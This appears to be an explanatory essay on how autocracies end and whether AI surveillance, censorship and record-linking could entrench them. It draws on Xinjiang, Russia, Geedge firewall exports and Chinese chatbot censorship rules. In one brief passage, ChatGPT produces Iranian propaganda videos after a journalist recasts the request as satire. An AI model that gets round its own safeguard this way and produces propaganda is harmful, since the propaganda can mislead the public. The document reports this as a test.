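# Whether AI could make authoritarian rule permanent, and what outside support for democracies could do about it

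## How autocratic governments have ended

An autocracy is a government that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. Closed autocracies, such as China and Saudi Arabia, hold no multiparty elections for the top office. Electoral autocracies, such as Russia and Egypt, hold these elections but restrict the press, the opposition or the vote so heavily that voters have no fair chance of replacing the government. Totalitarian governments, the most extreme autocracies, try to control all of public and private life. Nazi Germany and North Korea are the usual examples.

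*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, in which more than 4,200 scholars and country experts score the politics of 202 countries and territories. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side, so the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

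About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies, and 2.3 billion of them live in closed autocracies. The 74% figure depends heavily on the judgement that India, with well over a billion people, is an electoral autocracy.

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and media by an elected government. V-Dem's researchers use the term autocratization for both backsliding and existing autocracies becoming harsher. They list a country when its score on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy falls by more than 0.1 over several years. In 2025 the list had 44 countries, home to 3.4 billion people or 41% of the world's population, which is a record. Eighteen countries, with 5% of the population, were becoming more democratic. The list can shrink without democracy recovering, because a country also drops off once its decline stops. Nord and colleagues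 give Russia and Türkiye as cases where autocratization stopped because it had succeeded.

AI-enabled control is the use of AI to watch, identify, predict, censor, persuade or punish people in order to stay in power, and many autocratic governments now practise it. Some researchers argue that more advanced AI could block every way in which such governments have fallen. That argument tends to combine several ideas that need separate terms. A government is entrenched when it is much harder to remove than comparable past governments but can still be removed. It is permanent when its yearly chance of ending is so small that one would expect it to rule for many centuries. Lock-in is the point after which a previously open outcome, such as who rules, is settled for a very long time. The window is the period in which outside action can still affect whether control becomes entrenched. The difference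 between entrenched and permanent can be partly calculated from data on past autocracies.

### What counts as an ending

The fall of an autocratic ruler does not always end his government or bring democracy. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the same group went on ruling. Protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979 and ended his government, but Muslim clerics replaced it with a very different autocracy. Tunisia stopped being an autocracy after protests drove out Zine Ben Ali in 2011, and soldiers and civilian officials who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy.

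These cases come from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, a 2014 article by Geddes, Wright and Frantz that introduced a dataset designed to distinguish the three outcomes. The dataset's unit is the regime, meaning the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. A regime ends when that group loses power or when the rules change enough to bring in a different group, regardless of whether democrats or other autocrats come next.

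One dataset lists 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. Individual rulers lasted about seven years on average, and when a ruler fell, the regime survived about half the time. Countries stayed undemocratic for much longer than the median regime lasted, because one autocracy often followed another. The median unbroken stretch without democracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on which of two older democracy datasets one uses.

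It is easy to confuse how long a ruler lasts with how long autocracy lasts. The Shah of Iran fell in 1979, but at the end of 2025 Iranians still could not vote out their rulers.

Deciding where one regime stops and the next begins also takes judgement. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) counts smaller changes of rules as the end of a regime than Geddes and colleagues do. It covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016, including democracies as well as autocracies. For the years and countries that both datasets cover, it has 925 regimes and Geddes and colleagues have 487. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Shahs as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues count the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 as each ending a regime. Counting more changes makes governments look more fragile, so the Geddes dataset is the safer baseline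 for anyone worried about permanence.

### The exits

Autocratic governments have ended through removal by insiders, uprising, election, war, and the death of a leader. In the long dataset, coups by soldiers and by other insiders, such as a palace faction or members of a ruling party, are together the most common cause of breakdown, and the natural death of a leader is the rarest. *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, a short summary for general readers by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, attributes roughly half of all breakdowns to coups and foreign interventions combined, and only 5% to popular revolts.

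The 5% figure probably understates the role of revolts. Where several causes worked together, the coders had to pick the most important one, so when the army removes a ruler after mass protests, a common sequence, the case can be recorded as a coup. Tunisia in 2011 shows how much an uprising can achieve by changing the minds of people inside the government. Uprisings also come in waves. They peaked around 1848 and again in the 1920s, and in the decade before 2016 they were nearly as frequent again.

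The low rank of natural deaths seems at odds with the common view that succession endangers autocracies. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a briefing by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of totalitarian governments to external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. The danger probably lies in what the successors do, which would explain why so few regimes end when the leader dies. The Spanish dictatorship outlasted Franco, but people inside the system then dismantled it, largely within its own constitution. Djuve and colleagues class such endings as guided by the incumbents. Guided changes, which also include monarchies becoming republics and colonies gaining self-rule, form a very large share of their data. They belong on any list of ways autocracies end, even though nobody is overthrown.

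War has mattered most in ending totalitarian governments. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years, and they ended Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, who had ruled Cambodia for four years. The Soviet Union lasted 74 years and collapsed under a reforming leader. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years. No totalitarian government has yet lasted much beyond a century.

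The kind of autocracy makes a large difference to how long it lasts and how it goes. Geddes and colleagues separate four main types:

- In a military regime a group of officers rules and can restrain the leader. About 13% of these ended in any given year, and most left through elections or rule changes that the insiders themselves made.
- In a personalist regime one man controls policy and appointments. Coups, uprisings, rebels or invaders were involved in more than 80% of the endings. The median life for military and personalist regimes was eight years.
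- In a dominant-party regime a ruling party has some hold over the leader. These last longer, and force played a part in over 60% of their endings.
- Monarchies were the most durable, with about 2% ending per year. The number is small, though: 12 fell during the period and seven were still standing in 2010.

### The people a ruler depends on

Dictators depend on other people to arrest protesters, censor newspapers and guard borders, and those people can refuse. Svolik (2012) describes two conflicts that every dictatorship has to manage, one with the masses it rules and one with the elites who share in power. The conflict with elites has removed more dictators. Of the dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008, roughly two-thirds lost it by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those, or close to half of all dictators in the period.

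The two conflicts make each other worse. A security force strong enough to crush a crowd is also strong enough to remove the ruler, so expanding it protects him from one threat while increasing the other. He also needs to know who is loyal, but people who fear him have good reason to say they are loyal even if they aren't. A local official may hide unrest because reporting it would reveal his own failure, and a police chief who uncovers a plot may exaggerate it to get a bigger budget, or join it. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, which political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Much of the interest in AI-enabled control comes from the hope, or the fear, that machines could do the surveillance and enforcement without hiding information or changing sides.

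Rulers therefore work hard to keep insiders content, sometimes at the population's expense. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on repression, Kaire (2026) explains why human rights abuses rose in Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal after those countries opened up their economies. Party officials and officers saw new business owners and opposition figures as rivals, and leaders who needed those insiders reassured them by cracking down on outsiders. He estimates that about half of all autocracies followed the same pattern after opening up. If he is right, a government's harshness towards protesters partly reflects how much its leader needs the people around him.

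Removing an autocratic leader may therefore also change little. A US raid removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, from power in January 2026. Six months later, Kaire tentatively suggested that the raid might have given regime insiders room to gain more independence and influence.

Many rulers hold on to power because they fear what will happen to them if they lose it. Among personalist dictators who lost power, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A personalist ruler's chances of avoiding these fates are better if democracy follows than if another autocracy does, but they are still poor, so he has little reason to negotiate. Geddes and colleagues conclude that outsiders who want a negotiated end to such a regime would probably have to offer its leader a safe way out.

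### What came next

More than half of the autocratic regimes that ended after 1946 were replaced by another autocracy. Fewer than one in four changes of autocratic leader led to democracy, including changes that the regime survived in the total.

How a regime ended is closely tied to what followed. Fewer than one in five regimes forced out by a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion were followed by democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or rule changes made by insiders. The whole gap cannot be attributed to peaceful methods, because Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between countries. Dictatorships willing to hold an honest election may be in countries that were already well placed for democracy. Military regimes negotiate more readily than other types and are also the most likely to be followed by democracy.

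After the Cold War, autocracies that fell were more likely than before to become democracies. From 1990 to 2010 about two in three dominant-party regimes that fell became democracies, as did about half of the personalist ones. But of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended after 1945, only Nepal replaced it with democracy. Democracy may not last, either. Rulers fell in four countries in the Arab Spring, and by 2014 only Tunisia had democratised. V-Dem now classes Tunisia as an electoral autocracy again, after its sitting leader carried out a self-coup, seizing powers that the constitution denied him.

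In the V-Dem data, 70% of autocracies that begin a sustained opening complete the transition to democracy. This is also encouraging and fits the record of negotiated exits, but the figure covers only governments that had already started to loosen control.

### The arithmetic of lasting

We can compare an entrenched government with a permanent one by its yearly chance of ending, which is the probability that a government in power at the start of a year has fallen by its end. Of the 280 regimes in Geddes and colleagues' data, 226 had ended by 2010. The 280 regimes ruled for a combined 4,587 years, so the baseline is 226 divided by 4,587, or 4.9% a year.

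Call that yearly chance *h*. A government survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, two years with (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and *t* years with

(1 − *h*)^*t*

If an autocratic government has a 4.9% risk of ending each year, its chance of survival falls to one half after just under 14 years, which matches the median life that Geddes and colleagues report. The table shows the effect of lower rates.

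| Yearly chance of ending | Years until survival is a coin flip | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (all autocratic regimes, 1946–2010) | 14 | 22% | 0.6% | effectively zero |
| 2.5% (half the average) | 28 | 47% | 8% | about 1 in 70 billion |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 | 55% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.7% | 100 | 81% | 50% | 0.1% |
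| 0.07% | 1,000 | 98% | 93% | 50% |

If a new technology halved an autocratic government's yearly chance of ending, the typical regime would last 28 years, most of an adult's working life, instead of 14, and its chance of lasting a century would rise more than tenfold. This would be a disaster for the people living under it, and the regime would count as entrenched, but it would be far from permanent. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a yearly risk of about 0.07%, roughly 70 times lower than the historical average and nearly 30 times lower than that of the monarchies. The historical average would have to be halved about six times to reach that level.

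The same calculation is a reason not to read too much into a government's age. If every regime had a 4.9% chance of ending each year, about 2% would reach 75 years by luck alone, or around six out of 280. A few very old autocracies would therefore be expected even if none had found a special way to survive. Age is still some evidence of durability, because sturdier types of regime are over-represented among the survivors. For a government that has already lasted 50 years, an annual chance of ending nearer 2% than 5% seems a reasonable guess.

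The yearly chance of breakdown varies, although the formula treats it as fixed. Djuve and colleagues find that breakdown is more likely in poor countries, when growth is slow or negative, and under governments that mix democratic and autocratic features. The rate has also varied over time. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1% to 5% of the world's regimes broke down in any year, compared with about 20% in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. Breakdowns were fairly rare after 1995. The 4.9% average includes both the coup-prone 1960s and 1970s and the collapse of communism, so it may well be too high for an autocracy today. A sensible starting range is 2% to 5% a year, to be adjusted for the type of government and the state of its economy.

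Variation in the yearly risk of falling matters even more over the longest periods in the table. A government's chance of lasting is the product of its chances of surviving each year, so a few bad years can largely determine it. A government that faced no risk in ordinary years, but a 20% risk of falling once a century in a year like 1848, would have an 11% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.8 to the tenth power). A government can become entrenched by handling ordinary years better than its predecessors did, but to become permanent it would also have to be nearly safe in the worst year of every century, when the economy has failed, the old leader is dying and the army is unsure whom to obey.

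## How AI systems of control work

A government that wants to stop opposition early has to learn who its opponents are, find them and act against them. The secret police of the twentieth century did this with informers, patrols, card files and clerks. AI-enabled control splits the job into steps: collecting information, matching it to a named person, combining that person's records, scoring or flagging the person, sending an officer, and punishing the person. Software now does much of the work in the early steps, but people still do most of it in the later ones.

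*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) attributes AI's appeal to its scale, speed and efficiency. Security forces can use it to go through messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than by hand. As advanced models become cheaper to run, states with small budgets can do the same.

The best-documented system covering the whole chain is in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The authorities there have carried out mass detentions since late 2016, and credible estimates put up to a million people in political education camps. The police rely on a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which officers connect to through an app. Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*,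 the resulting report, describes a version from November 2017, so it is a better guide to the system's design than to what it can do now.

### Collecting information

Data collection depends mainly on rules that force people to identify themselves. Since July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, while a camera reads the number plate. Officials have taken DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Machines at some checkpoints log the identifying numbers of passing phones, and the owners are not told. Officers type in much of the remaining data during home visits, including a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car.

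AI makes the most difference in video surveillance. A guard can watch only a few screens at once, and police used to search recordings mainly after a crime, when they knew which hour to look at. Software that recognises faces and number plates turns all the footage into records that police can search by name. Estimates of the number of cameras in China run to hundreds of millions, though nobody outside the government knows the true figure.

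Camera counts are a poor guide to this ability. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* cites Reuters' figures of 160,000 surveillance cameras in Moscow, at least 3,000 of them with facial recognition, so the share could have been as low as 2%. The other cameras still mattered, because police can review stored footage later.

### Matching a face to a name

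Face-matching software first finds a face in the picture, crops it and turns it to a standard position. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then converts the face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose.

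The system holds one such list for everybody on a watchlist and compares each new face with all of them. A common measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

To get the top line of the formula, the computer multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the size of each list keeps the answer between −1 and 1. Two pictures of the same person should score close to 1, and pictures of two strangers should usually score close to 0. The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and the system sends an alert for any score above it. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more harmless ones.

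If 50,000 passengers pass through a station in a day and the watchlist has 10,000 names, the computer makes 500 million comparisons. Officers used to memorise photographs, which could work for a few dozen fugitives.

Facial recognition can misidentify people. In April 2026, police in St Petersburg stopped the rock singer Dmitry Galyaminsky because Russia's system had mistaken him for the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest*.

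Adding someone to a watchlist takes only a usable photograph. In June 2022 the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, Sfera, flagged the journalist Ivanov, and his news outlet, SOTA, worked out that the picture had come from its own Telegram channel. The International Press Institute reports that the officers who held him for several hours did not know why they were detaining him. Police detained 43 people in the metro that day. Officers who do not know the reason for an arrest have little basis for objecting to it, so separating the choice of whom to detain from the arrest itself may make refusals rarer.

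### Joining records and flagging people

Records from different agencies become far more useful when they carry the same identity number. A clerk might once have needed days to identify one person's car, phone, bank account and relatives. In Xinjiang the platform links all of these to the person's national identity card, and it sends an alert when something does not fit.

The triggers are mostly ordinary behaviour, such as using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to somebody else, staying abroad too long, or having a phone that has dropped off the network. Being related to someone who has just got a new phone number is enough. The app lists 36 types of person as problematic and 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's traffic from the local network.

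Human Rights Watch found that much of what the authorities advertised as advanced prediction appeared to consist of simple if-then rules, such as flagging a driver for investigation if they are not the vehicle's registered owner. Its researchers could not see into the central database, so more sophisticated software may have been running there. But the finding suggests that crude rules applied to very complete records were enough to identify people for a campaign of mass detention, and that a government doesn't need frontier AI for this step.

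Russia has linked its records in a similar way. Military enlistment offices flag the data of men who contest their conscription in court, according to the Civil Alliance of Russia, a rights group cited in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). The group's head said that police detained a 19-year-old client in the Moscow metro and took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 other young men were in the same position. If this account is right, filing a court appeal was enough to make a man a target for facial recognition cameras.

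Newer tools look for relationships as well as irregularities. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) uses leaked company files to describe Cyber Narrator, a program that the Chinese company Geedge Networks tested in Xinjiang from 2022. The program can graph a person's contacts, online groups and habits, and map the members of a monitored group to pick out unusual gatherings. It can also raise an alert when a chosen person enters a certain area, changes SIM card or makes an international call. This is the work of intelligence analysts, the most skilled labour that machine learning could replace in these systems.

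Chinese officials and police have started to use language models for the same step. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on Chinese police announcements, purchasing documents and state media reports. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city for officials and police. That month, police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, described a DeepSeek system that analyses suspects' movements and vehicle features. Many other local forces made similar announcements. Ryan and colleagues judge that these uses are at an early stage, and that the models are probably most useful for handling large amounts of data and guiding officials to act quickly.

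Monitoring opinion in minority languages is a clearer case of labour that AI could replace, because until now it has required people who speak them. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because the market is small, so the Chinese state is paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in those languages, and in Mongolian and Korean.

### Sending an officer

The Xinjiang platform sends "investigative missions" to officers' phones. For each mission, the officer visits a person, asks the questions on the screen, fills in a form and records whether the case needs a deeper investigation. The platform's code contains three instructions for people the system recognises at a checkpoint: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately.

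The software chooses whom to visit, but the visits require many people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit households and report on them. One official said colleagues' eyes were red from working so hard to keep up. In 2019 Human Rights Watch doubted that the region could sustain this much labour for long unless machines took over more of the data collection.

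The app also monitors the officers. It logs their location when they submit a report and scores them on completed tasks. This eases the dictator's dilemma a little, though officers can still enter false answers.

Russian police have used facial recognition to stop people on their way to protests. In May 2022, Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, stood alone in central Moscow with a poster calling for peace in Ukraine. A little over a week later, he entered a metro station on his way to an anti-war protest, and officers stopped him and told him that facial recognition had flagged him for his political activism. Lena Masri of Reuters begins her review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases with his.

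### Punishing

Card readers now identify banned people whom guards once had to recognise, so some punishment happens without an officer's decision. After several weeks in a Xinjiang detention centre, a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an orange alarm when he tried to enter a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places. Others found that they couldn't leave their home district because their identity cards set off the machines at checkpoints. Nobody had notified them, and they had no way to appeal.

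In Shanghai, the company iFlyTek built the 206 System, which combines data from police, prosecutors and courts and advises on whether to arrest a suspect. It was launched in 2019. Two academics with inside access to it, working with data from 2018 to 2021, confirmed that decisions on arrest, bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Defence lawyers do not see how the model works. Shanghai prosecutors also use a language-model system that recommends sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison has to explain the choice and complete an approval form.

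Chinese courts convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024, so software can hardly make conviction more likely, but it can reduce the work each case takes and make prosecutors more consistent. Officials in Anhui province say their system cuts case review time by 50% to 70%. The Supreme People's Court says AI will only assist and will never issue rulings.

Russia punished at least two people in cases reported in 2026 after finding them on surveillance footage. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* describes Sonya, a 15-year-old from the Stavropol region who wrote "Navalny", the name of the late opposition leader, on a bus stop. A court gave her 70 hours of compulsory labour. Yuri, a pensioner from Astrakhan, received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Neither case is good evidence of AI use, because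 the article mentions footage but does not establish that software matched a face. Officers from the police unit for combating extremism were also already monitoring the district where Sonya wrote on the bus stop. The cases do show that people can be sentenced for very small acts when police check the footage.

### Filtering internet traffic

China controls access to information through the Great Firewall, a collection of systems that inspect and block internet traffic. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) lists its main methods, which act at different stages of a visit to a website. A phone first asks a directory for the site's numerical address, and the firewall can inject a false answer. If the phone already has the right address, the firewall can block all traffic to that address. When an encrypted connection opens, the site's name usually travels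 unencrypted, so the firewall can read the name and cut the connection. If the site doesn't use encryption, the firewall can inspect the page request.

Users get around these blocks with VPNs and other proxies, which route traffic through a server outside the country. The firewall looks for traffic patterns typical of such tools and connects to suspected servers to test whether they behave like proxies. This is too much work to do by hand, but most of it consists of comparing traffic with lists and rules. AI plays a significant part only in classifying traffic whose content the censors cannot read.

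Geedge Networks, founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, sells internet censorship systems. Its main device, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is installed in telecom operators' networks and can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's traffic, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and an allied laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences became public. InterSecLab, one of the groups that analysed them, identified contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not name.

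The military government in Myanmar used Geedge's equipment to block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Pakistan brought in Geedge in 2023, after the Canadian company Sandvine left. Amnesty International's *Mass surveillance and censorship machine* (2025) documents a separate system that the Pakistani government uses to intercept phone calls and messages. Citing the same investigation, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the authorities can monitor 4 million users and need only a phone number to begin.

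The evidence for these capabilities is unusually strong. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code and ran it to see which kinds of traffic it reads and how operators write blocking rules. They also found quirks in the code that let them recognise similar devices inside the Great Firewall. Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, points out that Geedge is only one supplier, since its code matched one of three known systems that inject false DNS responses. He also reports that the researchers thought poorly of the code, which is buggy and partly copied from elsewhere.

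The leak suggests that outsiders have underestimated how much the censors block. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) took 6.9 million website names from the files and tested them from five locations. About 319,000 were censored somewhere, and 94% of those were missing from the two lists that researchers normally use to measure censorship.

### Removing posts and producing propaganda

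Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, so companies do most of the censoring. A typical system starts with lists of banned words. Programs called classifiers then estimate how likely a text, image or video is to break the rules. Depending on the score, the platform blocks the post, slows its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. The platform then uses the reviewer's decisions to train the classifier further. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also assigns risk scores to users and sells a tool that can check workplace group chats. Smaller firms buy such tools from Tencent and Baidu because that costs less than building their own.

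AI now does the first round of censorship and can remove banned material within seconds. Human reviewers still judge satire, coded jokes and newly sensitive subjects. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025. Employers asked for "political acumen" and offered most reviewers 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about 420 to 840 US dollars) a month. Reviewers' corrections train the software, so employers may well need fewer reviewers in future.

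A platform can often suppress a post without deleting it, by ranking it so low that few people find it. It can also move approved material up, so that users see what looks like spontaneous support for the government. Producing that material used to take writers, editors and animators, and AI lowers the cost. Global Voices reports that when a France 24 journalist asked ChatGPT to reproduce Iranian propaganda videos with Lego characters, the chatbot warned about propaganda once, then carried on after the journalist described the work as satire. The test shows that the tools can make such videos, but it did not measure how many people believe them.

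### Censorship inside language models

Chatbots can censor information before anyone posts it, and a Chinese national standard issued in 2025 sets numerical targets for this. Developers must reject any source of training text in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and 96% must pass. They then test the finished model with questions drawn from 31 categories of risk, the largest group of which concerns violations of "core socialist values". The model must refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden topics and less than 5% of those on permitted topics.

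Because of the last requirement, a developer can't meet the standard by building a model that refuses everything political. Developers therefore have an incentive to censor precisely, in ways an ordinary user will seldom run into. A companion set of test questions counts "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation.

After filtering the training text, developers can have people rate the model's answers, then train it to give answers like the ones people preferred. Companies elsewhere use the same technique to make chatbots helpful. Developers can also put a separate filter around the finished model. Ryan and colleagues tried to distinguish these layers by showing pictures to models from four Chinese companies, and to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pictures covered 12 sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and the researchers included harmless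 pictures for comparison. They asked for descriptions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times.

The Chinese models censored more, by refusing or by leaving out sensitive details. Refusals were especially common through providers based in Singapore, which suggests a filter outside the models. But the same models also refused when run through American providers, so part of the censorship is in the models. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the strongest signs of censorship, and its answers on Tiananmen changed more when the question was in Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 also moderated its answers, and DeepSeek's model was so much weaker that it may have omitted details because it lacked the information.

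Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter them, so their censorship also reaches users abroad. A skilled developer can retrain a model to remove some of the censorship, but most people who use a product built on the model will never know about it.

### The algorithm registry

China's government also wants to know how commercial systems rank and recommend material. Its Regulation on Algorithmic Recommendation Services, which took effect in March 2022, requires a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people to register the algorithm with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing covers the type of algorithm, its purpose, and the company's own assessment of its risks. Companies must update the filing when the details change, keep logs, and give inspectors technical help.

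Officials get a record of the declared settings of commercial systems and a right to look further. The record depends on honest filings and does not show every feed live. The requirement is stricter in practice for chatbots and other generative systems, because registration and a government security assessment work as approval before release.

The registry saves the state labour because companies write the documentation and do the first round of checking. The regulator can then ask for changes. In 2023 WeChat's video service changed its recommendations to favour what regulators called "wholesome" and "positive" content, and the regulator announced this in its bulletin.

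### Telling proven systems from advertised ones

Police forces want to look modern and vendors want to sell, so both exaggerate what their systems can do. An assessor should start by asking what kind of evidence supports a claim.

| Kind of evidence | What an assessor can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software that outsiders have run | The product can do this | Geedge's gateway, rebuilt by Ablove and colleagues |
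| Software that outsiders have taken apart | Officers receive these instructions | The Xinjiang police app |
| Court and detention records | Police acted on the result | The Russian cases that Masri reviewed |
| Purchasing documents | An agency ordered this | Alarms for gathering crowds in Zhangjiang Town, Shanghai |
| Police statements and state media | An agency wants credit for this | An arrest in Hangzhou 17 minutes after a camera match |
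| Vendors' advertising | A company hopes to sell this | A prisoner's "degree of viciousness" score from Tipsoft Technology |

By this standard, matching faces against a watchlist, joining records under one identity number, filtering national internet traffic, deleting posts automatically and building refusals into chatbots are proven. Reading emotions from prisoners' faces and predicting who will commit a crime are advertised but unproven, as are most police uses of language models. An announcement that a county police force has "integrated" DeepSeek could refer to a working investigative tool or a chatbot on an office computer.

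InterSecLab's list of Geedge's capabilities, quoted in OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries*, includes reputation scores for individual internet users. This claim comes from the company's leaked internal files, which are better evidence than a brochure, but a feature in the files may never have been used in a client country. Geedge claims on its website to have more than 40 "global service providers", The Globe and Mail found, while the leaked files suggest it has five foreign governments as clients. Both figures could be right if the larger one counts internet companies, with several in each country.

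Small details can reveal more about these systems than official descriptions do. When the system loses track of a phone or identity card, the Xinjiang app offers officers a menu of explanations, one of which is that the person has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasoned that a platform connected to similar systems in the rest of China would already have this information, which suggests that Xinjiang's platform was not connected to them. Similarly, if a government says that a machine does a job but companies keep advertising for people to do it, the machine probably can't do all of it yet.

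A government's silence about using an AI surveillance system is little evidence that it doesn't use one, and an assessor who waited for an admission would miss much of what the government does. Russian police arrested Nikolay Glukhin after a solo protest in the Moscow metro, and he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. Neither the case file nor the government's objections stated that police had used facial recognition on him. The court still treated its use as proven, based on his account and the form of the police search, and ruled for him in 2023. OVD-Info, a Russian rights group whose report the judges relied on, expects the ruling to affect similar cases.

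## Measuring whether they keep governments in power

A surveillance system can work as promised and still make no difference to how long a government lasts. Settling the question would require giving such systems to randomly chosen autocracies and seeing which ones fell, which nobody can do. Researchers instead study places where the technology arrived at different times or in different amounts. Many of these are in China, where some local police forces got their systems earlier than others.

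### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese prefectures

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of records from China. The first covers 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. The second covers 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial recognition companies, drawn from a finance ministry archive of nearly 3 million government contracts. The third contains the companies' registrations of new software. The study uses these records to follow China's prefectures, the level of government between province and county, quarter by quarter.

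When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread around the average) higher than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs.

Because of this pattern, comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less AI can't show whether AI reduces it. If police buy AI because people are protesting, prefectures with a lot of AI will also have a lot of protest, and the software will look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather, which affects unrest but can't be influenced by police purchases. A thunderstorm, for example, may keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China.

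They took 18 daily weather measures from the station nearest each prefecture and combined them with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in the country that day. A statistical procedure then kept the combinations that best predicted local unrest. This gave each prefecture a score, quarter by quarter, for how favourable conditions were to protest. The test was whether equally favourable conditions led to less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition. In simplified form:

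unrest = *b* × conditions + *c* × (conditions × police AI) + other terms

*b* is the effect of favourable conditions in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, and *c* is the change in that effect when the stock is one standard deviation larger. The other terms remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country at once. The table gives the rise in unrest, in standard deviations, when conditions become one standard deviation more favourable.

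| Technology that agencies had already bought | Rise in unrest with an average stock | Rise in unrest with a stock one standard deviation larger |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition for hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 (could be chance) |

A larger stock of police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, as one would expect if the value lies in being able to search the footage.

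Although the weather is random, the stock of AI isn't, and a prefecture that bought a lot of it may also have had a more capable police chief or better informers. The last row of the table is a check on this. If buying AI were merely a sign of competent local government, AI in hospitals should appear to calm protest too. Beraja and colleagues also found that past unrest did not explain the result and that allowing for police hiring barely changed it. A causal effect is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. The margin of error on the basic estimate for police AI ranges from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

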